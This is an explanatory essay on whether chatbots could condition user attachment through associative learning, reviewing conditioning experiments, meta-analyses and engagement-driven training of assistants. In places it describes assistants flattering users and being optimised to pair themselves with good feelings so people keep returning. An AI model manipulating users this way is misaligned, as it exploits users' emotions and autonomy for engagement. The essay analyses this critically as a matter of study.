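# Can conversational AI condition user attachment through associative learning?

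## What would it mean for a chatbot to condition attachment?

Conditioning is a form of associative learning, in which a person or animal learns that two events go together or that an action brings a result. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, began to salivate at the sound of a metronome after hearing it a few times before being fed. Similarly, people can come to like a brand or a tune because it repeatedly appears alongside something pleasant. Chatbots now give users a lot of praise, comfort and practical help, usually under one name and icon. Whether this could shape how users feel about a chatbot, and how hard they find it to do without one, depends partly on how people learn and partly on how companies train these systems.

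A woman might, for example, lie awake at one in the morning before a medical scan. She opens an app and types that she cannot stop imagining the worst. The app's assistant is called Robin and has a round green icon and an even, friendly manner. Robin tells her that many people feel dread the night before, asks exactly what the doctor said, and suggests one thing to do in the morning. The woman breathes more easily and puts the phone down.

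Robin's name, icon and manner are the conditioned stimulus, the initially neutral thing whose value may change. The comforting words are the unconditioned stimulus, the thing that already feels good. Much of the comfort in kind words comes from earlier learning, so "unconditioned" here means only that they would have soothed her without Robin. Her relief is the unconditioned response. If, after many such nights, she feels a little of that relief at the sight of the green icon alone, it has become a conditioned response.

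These labels are harder to apply to real use. The icon appears when she is most frightened, so Robin is paired with fear as well as relief, and only evidence can show which of the two Robin comes to evoke. The conditioned stimulus is also unclear, but it may be the whole assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, found that users who showed attachment mostly directed it at the AI itself as they experienced it, and less often at a constructed character with a name and a backstory.

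### Pavlovian, evaluative and operant conditioning

In Pavlovian conditioning, two stimuli occur together whatever the learner does, and a response to one of them, such as salivation, sweating or blinking, changes. Evaluative conditioning is the special case in which the response is liking. The review *Associative learning of likes and dislikes* (2001) gives the standard definition as a change in the liking of a stimulus that results from its pairing with other, positive or negative stimuli. In operant conditioning, the consequence of a person's action changes how often she repeats it.

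All of these could happen to the woman with the scan. Her body relaxes when she sees the icon (Pavlovian), she comes to like Robin more (evaluative), and she types out her fears sooner the next time because doing so brought relief (operant). One could also happen without the others. For example, she might return every night without feeling any fondness for Robin.

Robin's comfort arrives only because the user wrote something, which complicates the scheme. In *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, the psychologist Jan De Houwer (2007) describes a light that signals when pressing a lever will bring food. Robin resembles this light. The light may well become more likeable, but because the food depends on the press, De Houwer classes this separately as "operant evaluative conditioning" and notes that very little research exists on it. His everyday example of ordinary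 evaluative conditioning is a soft-drink advertisement that shows a brand beside smiling people, where the viewer doesn't have to do anything. Experiments that work like the advertisement therefore apply to chat only if pairings a person brings about herself work much like pairings she merely watches.

De Houwer also separates three meanings of conditioning: a procedure (someone pairs the brand with smiles), an effect (the pairing changes how much people like the brand), and a mental process (an association forms automatically in memory). He recommends the second meaning, which the rest of this discussion follows. Chatbots are obviously paired with pleasant things, but we cannot know whether the pairing changes anything until someone compares it with a suitable control, such as the same assistant and the same amount of comfort presented separately. If there is a change, the process that causes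 it is a separate question.

Writers on AI often use "conditioning" more loosely, usually to mean operant reinforcement. Morgan and Ackerman's *Co-Creative Vulnerability* (2026), for example, starts from the Skinner box, in which a rat presses a lever for food. It then draws on social media and game design to argue that commercial chatbots keep people using them through praise ("that's a brilliant idea!"), responsiveness and unbroken conversation. This mechanism is entirely operant, because praise follows a message and makes the next one more likely. The paper doesn't address changes in how much users like a name or persona. It is also a position paper, which proposes studies but presents no user data. Its argument may be right, but it doesn't support the claim that pairing makes people fond of an assistant.

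### Liking, attachment and emotional dependence

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the pull to seek it again. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, note that the two usually rise and fall together but can diverge, so that people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

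Attachment is a bond with a particular figure, and developmental psychology has fairly strict criteria for it. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, take their criteria from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth, who treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond. An affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally, and is with one figure whom no other can replace. The person wants to stay near or in touch with the figure, and involuntary separation is distressing. The bond becomes an attachment only if the person also seeks the figure out for comfort and security (a "safe haven") and gains from the figure the confidence to go off and do other things (a "secure base"). Khan and Blagrove make this last condition the deciding one, and fondness, trust and long hours of use do not meet it. Hours are an especially poor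 guide, since the first long-term study of how infants form attachments found that the person a baby singled out was not reliably the one who did most of the daily care.

Robin served as a safe haven that night, at least in a small way. Tiredness and illness, as well as danger, can set off attachment behaviour, and Khan and Blagrove mention a distressed user at three in the morning. But we can't tell from one night whether she would choose Robin over an equally soothing alternative, whether she would miss Robin, or whether Robin helped her face the scan with more courage.

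Researchers disagree about whether any chatbot user meets the full standard for attachment. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps (chatbots built for an ongoing relationship) show all four established markers: they stay close to the app, become distressed when separated from it, and use it as a safe haven and a secure base. He concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Khan and Blagrove, writing mainly about robots, agree with earlier reviewers that no current human–robot relationship qualifies. The two sides disagree largely because they accept different kinds of evidence. De Freitas draws on interviews, surveys, trials and users' posts after an app changed. Khan and Blagrove want behavioural tests of what people do under distress, and they would count a bond as selective only if an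 alternative partner was available.

A user is emotionally dependent on the assistant when their reliance on it for emotional needs is hard to reduce and crowds out other things they value. It is difficult to tell when ordinary reliance becomes dependence. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, whatever the amount of use. It treats harm as a separate matter, and its data support the distinction. Of 114 conversations donated by users of two companion apps, 63.2% showed behaviours linked to overreliance and 10.5% showed observable harm.

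OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws a similar line at exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. It reported this number under the heading of emotional reliance, which shows how easily attachment and reliance are conflated. The number does not measure how many people would struggle to stop using ChatGPT.

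A man who enjoys his assistant's dry jokes but would switch to a cheaper rival tomorrow likes it without being attached to it or dependent on it. A widow might be attached to a companion app without depending on it if she tells it about her day and would grieve if the company closed it, but still sees her friends and sleeps well. De Freitas thinks attachment can be beneficial. Dependence can also occur with little liking. Someone may open an app every evening because he knows no other way to calm down, and try to stop and fail, even though he finds the replies stale and regards the app as a tool.

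### How an assistant learns from ratings and use

A company that builds an assistant begins with a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later steps for ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model further on examples of ideal replies. Then comes reinforcement learning: the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every reply by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. In the common version, raters see two replies, A and B, and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a rater choosing A comes out as

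P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The assistant then trains against these predicted scores.

Users can also serve as raters, in place of hired staff. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used people's heart reactions to replies from Meta's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they built a set of a million examples with a higher share of hearts and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would receive one. They combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Developers can also use what people do instead of the opinions they express. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on trained annotators for the characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger,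 but they also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and used that prediction to help choose training examples. They describe their models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics".

A developer can apply the same pressure without retraining the model. *SAGE* (2026) reports on Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose developers compare versions of its standing instructions mainly by how many users return the next day. They chose this measure over clinical scales because the software logs it automatically, and they defend it by citing an association between heavier use of Ash and greater improvement in depression symptoms. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a model by how long, how often or how approvingly people use it.

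Reinforcement learning takes its name from the psychology of reward, which makes it easy to confuse the model's learning with the user's. Scores reinforce the model's replies during training, while the comfort a user gets from the chatbot may reinforce their visits. Reinforcement learning undoubtedly works on models, but that isn't evidence about whether chatbots condition their users.

### Three claims

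The worry about chatbots and conditioning consists of three claims:

1. Pairing changes liking. When an assistant's name, voice, icon or persona repeatedly accompanies praise, comfort or relief, users come to like it more because of the pairing.
2. The change can grow into attachment or emotional dependence.
3. Training for engagement would find the effect and use it, producing an assistant that pairs itself with good feelings because doing so keeps people coming back.

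Evidence for the first claim typically consists of ratings that shift after a series of pairings. Such pairings can make people like a soft drink more without making them turn to it when frightened. Supporting the second claim would require showing that the added liking leads people to seek the assistant out in distress or find it hard to give up. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) offers one theory of how this might happen, describing a socially anxious user whose hopes of a patient listener are met repeatedly until he comes to see the chatbot as dependable. The paper acknowledges that its model lacks direct empirical evidence. The user could also reasonably learn from experience that the chatbot will respond well, without any evaluative conditioning. Liking may not even be a good measure of attachment. In a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some markers of attachment to relationship-seeking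 assistants rose while the assistants' appeal declined.

The third claim concerns an optimisation process, and human psychology alone cannot establish it. Even if people can be conditioned, training might not favour replies that condition them, because an update can only favour what the reward measures. A rating of one reply reflects how the user received that reply, and reflects little of a bond that forms over weeks. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model. However, developers also choose between whole models based on usage. Nie and colleagues ran live comparisons of seven days each, long enough for slower effects to begin to influence the results.

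The inference doesn't hold in reverse either. Suppose that training for engagement produces a warmer, more flattering assistant and that people use it more. They may be returning for the answers or because they are lonely, and the pairing may contribute nothing. The first two claims could also be true and the third false. There could still be a problem in that case, because a product team can write praise and comfort into a persona by hand.

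## How much does pairing with good feelings change what people like?

Praise and comfort written into an AI's persona would condition users only if pairing something with good feelings changes how much people like it. Psychologists have tested this in more than two hundred studies, mostly with pictures and words rather than conversation. On average, the effect is moderate when people have no opinion of the thing beforehand and small when they already know it.

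### A standard experiment

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Dislike Chocolate*, ran a typical experiment, although they tried to lower liking rather than raise it. They showed 102 female undergraduates pairs of pictures on a computer for about six minutes. Each pair consisted of a food picture (the conditioned stimulus) and an emotional photograph (the unconditioned stimulus), shown together for two seconds, with a second and a half between pairs. There were five pictures of chocolate and five of fruit. The fifty emotional photographs, half pleasant and half unpleasant, came from a collection that researchers use to evoke emotion. Each food picture appeared in ten pairings, for a hundred in all.

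For 52 of the women, chocolate always appeared with unpleasant photographs and fruit with pleasant ones. For the other 50, both foods appeared with pleasant photographs half the time and unpleasant ones the other half. This control group is important because people can come to like something just by seeing it often, and a series of unpleasant photographs may lower anyone's mood. Both groups saw the food equally often and saw both kinds of photographs, so a difference between them must come from which photographs appeared with which food. Many early experiments had no such control group. Baeyens and De Houwer (1995) conceded this about most of the field but doubted that the omission was as serious as a critic had claimed.

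Wang and colleagues then measured liking directly and indirectly. For the direct measure, participants rated the attractiveness and pleasantness of each food picture from 1 to 7. The indirect measure was the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Chocolate shares a key with good words in some rounds and with bad words in others. Someone who sorts faster when chocolate shares a key with bad words presumably associates the two, whatever she says about chocolate.

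On the ratings, the control group preferred chocolate to fruit by 0.60 points, while the other group preferred fruit by 1.43 points. Psychologists usually divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, and call the result d. Here d was 1.28, which is very large, and on the sorting test it was 0.48. Some of the difference came from people liking fruit more, because it was paired with pleasant things throughout.

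The effect was smaller for real chocolate than for the pictures, and smaller still for eating. The experimenters gave each woman 120 small wrapped chocolates and eight minutes to taste and rate them. Women who had seen chocolate paired with unpleasant photographs rated the taste a little lower than the control group did (d = 0.41). They also ate about 34 grams, compared with 38 in the control group, but that difference is less than one chocolate and could easily be due to chance. With only about fifty women in each group, the study would probably have missed a small effect on eating, so it can't rule one out. Still, how much a woman liked the taste accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much she ate, so even a real change in liking may have little effect on behaviour.

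Participants might also give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Five women guessed the study's purpose, but the results were much the same without them.

The way these experiments measure conditioning makes the effect look bigger than a chatbot's would be. *What is Evaluative Conditioning Anyway?* defines the effect as a relative difference in responses. Experiments often compare something paired with pleasant stimuli to something paired with unpleasant ones, so the difference includes both an increase in liking for the first and a decrease for the second. An assistant that only ever comforts people could produce only the increase.

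### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The best-known account of how an association builds up with repetition comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*. They developed it for animal learning. On each occasion when a cue and an outcome occur together, the strength of the association, V, changes by

change in V = αβ(λ − total V).

Here α is how noticeable the cue is, and β is how quickly this kind of outcome produces learning. λ is the most learning the outcome can support, and it is higher for more intense outcomes. Total V is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so it represents how strongly the learner already expects the outcome. The term in brackets therefore measures surprise. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) credits the psychologist Leon Kamin with the idea that animals learn about an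 event only so far as it surprises them, which the rule put into mathematics.

If αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1, we can calculate how V changes for the woman who wrote to Robin the night before her scan. (These values make the arithmetic easy and do not come from data on users.) At first the green icon means nothing to her, so V is 0. The first comforting reply adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. The second adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, which brings V to 0.36, and the third adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.36), or about 0.13, which brings it to about 0.49. After ten comforting replies V is about 0.89, and the next ten raise it only to about 0.99.

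Now suppose that Robin also has a voice, as noticeable as the icon, and that she sees the icon and hears the voice with every reply. The first reply adds 0.2 to each, bringing total V to 0.4, so the second adds only 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 to each. Because total V can't exceed 1, neither can get past 0.5. If the voice were more noticeable than the icon, it would take more than half of the total, which psychologists call overshadowing.

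When the icon keeps appearing without the comfort, λ falls to 0 and the same rule lowers V, a process called extinction. If V is 0.89, the first dry, unhelpful session changes it by 0.2 × (0 − 0.89) = −0.18.

| Number of sessions | Icon alone, with comfort | Icon sharing credit with a voice | Icon without comfort, after ten comforting sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
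| 3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The order in which cues are introduced also matters. If the company adds the voice only after ten comforting sessions with the icon, the woman already expects comfort, so it hardly surprises her. The voice gains about 0.02 from its first session and can never get much beyond 0.05. Kamin called this blocking. The surroundings compete in the same way, because a dark bedroom or the phone itself also counts as a cue under the rule. If comfort comes just as often in that bedroom without Robin, for instance from a friend's messages, she should associate it mostly with the bedroom and the phone, and very little with Robin.

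The rule also changes V only for cues that are present. Extinction requires sessions without comfort, and someone who deletes the app and no longer sees its icon has none, so her association should stay the same even after a month away.

### Where liking breaks the rule

Liking follows the rule in one respect. In *Why Do We Like the iPhone?*, Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) report that evaluative conditioning gets stronger with more pairings and levels off at about twenty, roughly as in the example. They add that a single pairing might sometimes be enough, but experimental evidence for this in people is rare.

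Cue competition fits less well. In ordinary Pavlovian conditioning, the cue has to help predict the outcome, so random co-occurrence produces no learning. Walther and colleagues conclude that changing what people like seems to require only that two things sometimes occur together. In their example, an adored colleague makes the iPhone more attractive even if each sometimes appears without the other. The review *Associative learning of likes and dislikes* likewise found data suggesting that liking can change under conditions that don't support other Pavlovian learning. If this is right, Robin could become more likeable even to someone who gets just as much comfort from her friends, and a voice added late might still gain from the pairing. The evidence is mixed, however. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment on conversations with unseen strangers in which a stranger's appeal depended on whether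 other, already attractive strangers were present. The experimenters used the Rescorla-Wagner rule to explain the result.

The clearest departure is in extinction. After the pairings, Baeyens and colleagues (1988) showed people the once-neutral items alone. The acquired likes and dislikes did not weaken, and they were still there two months later. In *Resistance to extinction in evaluative conditioning*, Vansteenwegen, Francken and colleagues (2006) paired pictures of faces with electric shocks and then stopped the shocks. The participants' skin soon stopped reacting to the faces, which suggests that they no longer expected a shock. But on a reaction-time measure of liking, the same participants responded to the faces as negatively as before. That study tested learned dislikes, and a learned fondness might behave differently. If it behaves the same way and a company made Robin brisk and businesslike,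 users could soon stop expecting comfort but still like Robin.

Later experiments complicated the claim that liking never extinguishes. Gawronski, Gast and De Houwer (2015), in *Is evaluative conditioning really resistant to extinction?*, ran three experiments with 784 people. Showing the items alone weakened the effect on people's ratings, but only among those who had already rated the items once, straight after the pairings. It had no effect on a reaction-time measure in either group. The researchers concluded that people had changed how they arrived at a rating, but not their underlying evaluation. *Testing the judgment-related account for the extinction of evaluative conditioning* (2020) followed this up with 2,181 people and the more sensitive Implicit Association Test. The indirect measure again showed no extinction, but this time rating any items beforehand, even unrelated ones, was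 enough to weaken the effect on later ratings. There seems to be no good explanation for this yet. It is a problem for chatbot studies, because if users rate how much they like an assistant every week, the repeated ratings might contribute to any decline the study finds.

Changing what people think of the pleasant thing may weaken a learned liking more than taking the pleasant thing away. Walther and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants learned to like some items through pairing, then heard bad things about what the items had been paired with. Their liking for the items fell too. A user who discovers that Robin calls everybody's idea brilliant might cool towards Robin in the same way, if she still connects Robin with the praise.

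### The average effect in two meta-analyses

*Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.58. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the favourable pairings would like the item more than a random person from the comparison group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the pairings had no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, the average shift is between half a point and three-quarters of a point. A shift of that size is easy to detect in a group but would be hard to notice in any one person.

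The narrow interval is for the average effect, so it is a poor guide to what a particular procedure will do. Hofmann and colleagues attributed about 70% of the variation between studies to real differences and the rest to chance. Effects were larger when people knew which things had been paired, although how much this knowledge matters is still disputed. They were also larger when people could consciously see the pleasant or unpleasant stimulus, and larger in self-reports than on indirect measures. A substantial part of the effect survived extinction, but it was smaller than straight after the pairings, so the early claim of complete resistance was too strong, at least for the average study.

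*Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis published in *Psychological Bulletin* in August, found a much smaller effect in studies that used pairing to change how people already felt about something, usually in order to change what they did. The average across 505 results from 23,845 people was g = 0.21 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). In the comparison above, that is about 56 times in a hundred instead of 64. The effect was smaller on delayed tests than on immediate ones, and larger on attitudes and behaviour than on what people said they intended to do. There were some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, in which case even 0.21 may be too high, but the studies varied too much for a firm conclusion. The paper calls the procedures "minimally efficient" for changing attitudes and behaviour.

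The most obvious reason for the gap is that the two meta-analyses addressed different questions. In a typical laboratory study, the conditioned stimulus is a stranger's face or an invented logo. Walther and colleagues point out that these experiments show liking being formed, since participants had hardly any to begin with. By contrast, someone who has eaten chocolate since childhood has thousands of pleasant experiences of it to weigh against fifty brief pairings with unpleasant photographs. She also knows other things about chocolate, such as its price and its effect on her teeth, that the photographs don't change.

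Prior opinions probably don't explain the whole gap. The 2025 collection also included delayed tests and measures of behaviour, and the chocolate experiment shows how quickly an effect can fade between seeing a picture and eating the chocolate. Hofmann and colleagues also found larger effects on self-reports, whereas the 2025 meta-analysis found larger ones on indirect measures. A simple but speculative explanation is that people repeat the opinion they already hold when asked about something familiar, but have only the pairings to go on when asked about a new logo.

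### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these studies have little to do except watch. Wang and colleagues told the women to pay close attention because questions would follow. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) used a procedure closer to advertising. People recruited online watched a slideshow that paired four invented brand logos with pleasant and unpleasant words. Each of the 96 pairings lasted two and a half seconds, and the researchers checked three times that people were still watching. Real advertisements have no such checks, and other things in the room compete for the viewer's attention. Laboratory work on brands therefore shows that pairing can make a new logo more likeable, but not how large the effect is in real advertising.

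The review *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023) names relevance to everyday life as one of the field's most important open questions, even after decades of research. In *Evaluative conditioning off the track*, Vogel calls the effect's importance in realistic settings still "largely theoretical". He found the effect in video games, where players move around and choose what to attend to, but concluded that current theories are too coarse to predict what will happen outside the laboratory. A game is probably a better model of chatting than a slideshow is, because the player is busy with something else and her actions determine much of what she sees.

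Research on food and drink has done the most to test behaviour, and its results are mixed. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues review, people who had seen snacks paired with pictures of obesity and heart surgery chose snacks over fruit less often. In another, pictures of illness led to healthier choices whether they had appeared with snacks or with fruit. Conditioning can't explain that result, and the pictures may have reminded people of their health. A third experiment changed people's attitudes to snacks, measured indirectly, but not what they bought in a virtual supermarket. In a study that paired beer with negative words and pictures, participants drank less for up to a week. The evidence is also thin in places. Uram and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative conditioning of attitudes towards nutrition*, searched for experiments that paired food with pictures of bodies and found 162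 records, of which three met their criteria.

Timing may matter for chatbots in particular. *Effect of evaluative conditioning on implicit and explicit attitudes toward alcohol* (2017) compared showing the two items in a pair at the same time with showing them one after the other, in 114 people. Showing them in sequence had more effect on attitudes and on intentions to buy alcohol, and the difference in intentions was still present a week later. Robin's icon is on the screen before the comforting words arrive, which is closer to a sequence. However, a single study of this size is weak evidence, and the paper's pooled analysis of all the experiments that could be found on conditioning and alcohol included only four, with 420 people in total.

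### First-time and established users

For someone using an unfamiliar assistant for the first time, the 2010 figure of 0.52 is the better guide. The name, icon and manner are new to her, and the effect would level off within twenty comforting replies, which she might receive in a week. But few people come to a chatbot with no opinion. She may distrust AI in general or have heard a friend praise this product, and either would bring the figure closer to 0.21.

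Someone who has used the same assistant for a year looks more like the people in the 2025 meta-analysis. He knows how often it gets things wrong and whether it has helped him at work, and one more kind reply adds very little to that. If the effect does level off after a few dozen pairings, conditioning had mostly done what it could to his liking in his first weeks. Extra praise might still bring him back more often, but probably not because he is growing fonder of the icon. A company or a worried relative wants to know what he will do next month, and effects on behaviour measured after a delay tend to be small or uncertain.

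Some features of chat could make both figures too low. Relief from late-night dread is a stronger experience than seeing a stock photograph of a puppy, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts more learning from stronger outcomes. Conversations are also spread over days, and Ingendahl and colleagues cite evidence that spaced pairings have larger effects than crowded ones. One difficulty is that users bring about the comfort themselves, by writing. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* reports seven experiments in which people's own actions produced the pleasant or unpleasant result. Their liking changed by d = 1.25 on average, more than twice the figure in the 2010 meta-analysis. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the designs differ, and these were short laboratory tasks, but the result gives no reason to think that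 pairings work less well when people cause them. Attempts to undo the effect had inconsistent results and strengthened it in some of the experiments.

Other features suggest a smaller effect. Nobody tells chatbot users to study the icon, and most of them are thinking about their problem. Assistants also misunderstand people, refuse requests and make mistakes, so the icon is paired with unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones, like the chocolate in Wang and colleagues' control group. The net effect is hard to estimate, but as a rough guess, pairing could add about half a standard deviation to a newcomer's liking for an assistant, and a fifth or less to an established user's. Both numbers are based on experiments with pictures and words, and an experiment that varied the pairing within real conversations could easily show that they are wrong.

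## Does conditioning work when people do not notice it?

In most of the experiments behind these estimates, anyone who paid attention could see which items appeared with pleasant things. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people need to notice these pairings for their liking to change. If liking changes only when someone notices a pairing and remembers it, a user who learns how an assistant works can reconsider why she likes it, but if liking changes without her noticing, she has little to reflect on. Most of the evidence suggests that people do need to notice. This gives chatbot users limited protection, because they easily notice that the assistant is being kind to them.

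Contingency awareness means knowing which things were paired, and a person can have it without knowing what effect the pairing had. The woman who wrote to Robin before her scan knows that Robin comforted her, but she may attribute her fondness to Robin's good sense.

### Two accounts of how liking changes

On the dual-process account, pairing can change liking in two ways. Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018), in *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, call the first associative learning. When two things repeatedly come to mind together, a link forms between them, and thinking of one brings the other to mind. The link reflects only that they occurred together. Someone who takes aspirin for headaches will link the two, even though she knows aspirin relieves headaches. A smoker who keeps hearing that smoking causes cancer will link those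 two even if he doesn't believe it.

The second way is propositional learning, in which a person forms an idea of how two things are related and accepts or rejects it. One such idea is that aspirin relieves headaches, which is a reason to view aspirin favourably. Gawronski and Bodenhausen think both kinds of learning can happen at once.

De Houwer and other defenders of the propositional account think the second kind is enough. In their view, a pairing works as evidence. Someone who keeps seeing a soft drink beside smiling people may conclude that people enjoy it, and so like it more. She can't draw this conclusion unless she has noticed that the drink and the smiles appear together.

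The two accounts make different predictions about Robin, whose icon the woman sees both when she feels dread and when she feels relief. If links form automatically, the icon should come to evoke a little of the dread, much as aspirin brings headaches to mind, even though she knows that Robin relieves it. If only her beliefs matter, the icon should make her think of help without evoking dread. Gawronski and Bodenhausen would test this by comparing her considered opinion of Robin with her spontaneous reaction, as measured by something like the Implicit Association Test.

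Most experiments have tested a simpler prediction, about whether people must be aware of the pairings. *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the propositional account requires this awareness, while the dual-process account allows links to form without it. The paper also describes a third account, implicit misattribution, in which people mistake a good feeling caused by one thing for a reaction to another. Misattribution should work best when people don't know where the feeling came from.

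### The surveillance task

The best-known evidence for conditioning without awareness comes from an experiment that Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published in 2001. Participants watched a stream of words and pictures and pressed a key whenever a particular target appeared. Among the other items, one Pokémon character always appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Afterwards, people preferred the first character, even if they couldn't describe the pairings. The effect size was g = 0.27, about half the average in the 2010 meta-analysis.

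*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in twelve laboratories, including Olson's. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and Olson and Fazio approved the procedure. Each participant saw 430 screens for 1.5 seconds each. Twenty screens showed one character with something pleasant, and another twenty showed a second character with something unpleasant. The participants then filled in two unrelated questionnaires, chose quickly between pairs of characters, and answered questions about what they had noticed.

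The result depended on who counted as unaware. Under Olson and Fazio's rule, a participant was aware only if she correctly described both pairings when asked open questions, such as whether she had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Someone who noticed that one character came with nice pictures but missed the other pairing counted as unaware. Moran and colleagues therefore added three rules under which more people counted as aware. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, who had all worked on the replication, later combined the four rules in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (2022) and excluded anyone who counted as aware under any of them.

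| Who counted as aware, and was left out | People remaining | Effect among them (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly (original rule) | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| Said, when asked, that one character always came with good things and another with bad | 755 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
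| Said so and also identified the characters, without merely guessing | 1,060 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Aware under any of these rules | 665 | 0.00 | −0.11 to 0.10 |

A clear effect remained only under the original rule. Kurdi and colleagues traced it to the 333 people who had noticed something, but not enough to count as aware under that rule. The effect among them was 0.36, about as large as among the 110 people who had described both pairings.

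Olson and Fazio read the results differently, calling them an "unqualified replication" in a reply printed with the replication. They pointed out that the effect went in the predicted direction in eleven of the twelve laboratories under their own rule, and in at least nine under each of the others. The results under the four original rules didn't differ significantly from one another. They added that the broader rules can exclude people who were unaware. For example, someone who has come to like a Pokémon without knowing why may guess that it appeared with the nice pictures, and so be counted as aware.

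This objection is reasonable, because the broader rules could remove the people on whom unnoticed conditioning had worked. But some participants probably noticed a pairing and forgot it before anyone asked. They would count as unaware even though their liking had changed in the ordinary way, which should have made an unnoticed effect look larger than it was. The rules are also unreliable. Kurdi and colleagues found that nearly half of the participants counted as aware under a rule that few people met but unaware under one that many people met.

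The data don't rule out a very small effect, perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation. In the earlier comparison of two random people, that means about 53 times in a hundred instead of 50. The older studies don't suggest a much larger effect. Moran and colleagues combined 23 of them and found an average effect of 0.20, which fell to 0.07 when they adjusted for unpublished studies that found no effect.

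### Preventing people from noticing or remembering

Questions asked afterwards measure what people remember, which may differ from what they noticed at the time. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent people from noticing. In the first of three experiments in *Subliminal influence on preferences*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) paired drawings of cars with pleasant or unpleasant sounds, ten times each. Some cars stayed on the screen for a full second. Others appeared for 17 milliseconds, with a visual pattern before and after to block them out. They used sounds so that people could take in both halves of a pair at once, which is necessary for automatic learning according to some theories.

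After each pairing, participants tried to pick the car they had just seen out of eight. They were right 88% of the time for the one-second displays and 21% of the time for the shorter ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers made the shorter displays just visible enough that an automatic process might still work. Even so, the sounds had no detectable effect on how much people liked the cars shown more briefly, though they did change how much people liked the cars shown for a second. A second experiment gave the same result.

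In their third experiment, Heycke and colleagues left out the task of identifying the cars, which might have interfered with subtle learning, and found "some indication" of an effect for cars shown for 20 milliseconds. The effect may be real but fragile, or it may be due to chance. Six earlier experiments from the same laboratory had found nothing. In *Overcoming Correlational Pitfalls*, Dedonder, Corneille and colleagues varied whether pairs appeared at the centre of people's vision or towards its edge, and concluded that conditioning occurs only when people explicitly take in the pairs.

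A chatbot's icon stays visible for minutes at a time, so users are more likely to forget what it was paired with than to miss seeing it. After a year, a user remembers few of her conversations, and her liking for the chatbot might outlast her memory of what produced it. Researchers usually test memory of a pairing by showing people each item again and asking whether it appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. If people answer incorrectly, researchers class them as unaware of that pairing.

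Ingendahl and colleagues found a flaw in this test that could hide unnoticed conditioning. Suppose someone who is afraid of dogs sees a logo paired with a puppy. She remembers the puppy and answers "unpleasant", but the researchers consider puppies pleasant, so they count her as unaware. She also dislikes the logo, so her case looks like unaware conditioning in reverse. For one typical set of pictures, Ingendahl and colleagues estimated that about 4% of people would find a supposedly pleasant picture neutral or worse. They devised a correction based on how each participant felt about the pictures. With this correction, four experiments with 502 people still showed no sign of unaware conditioning.

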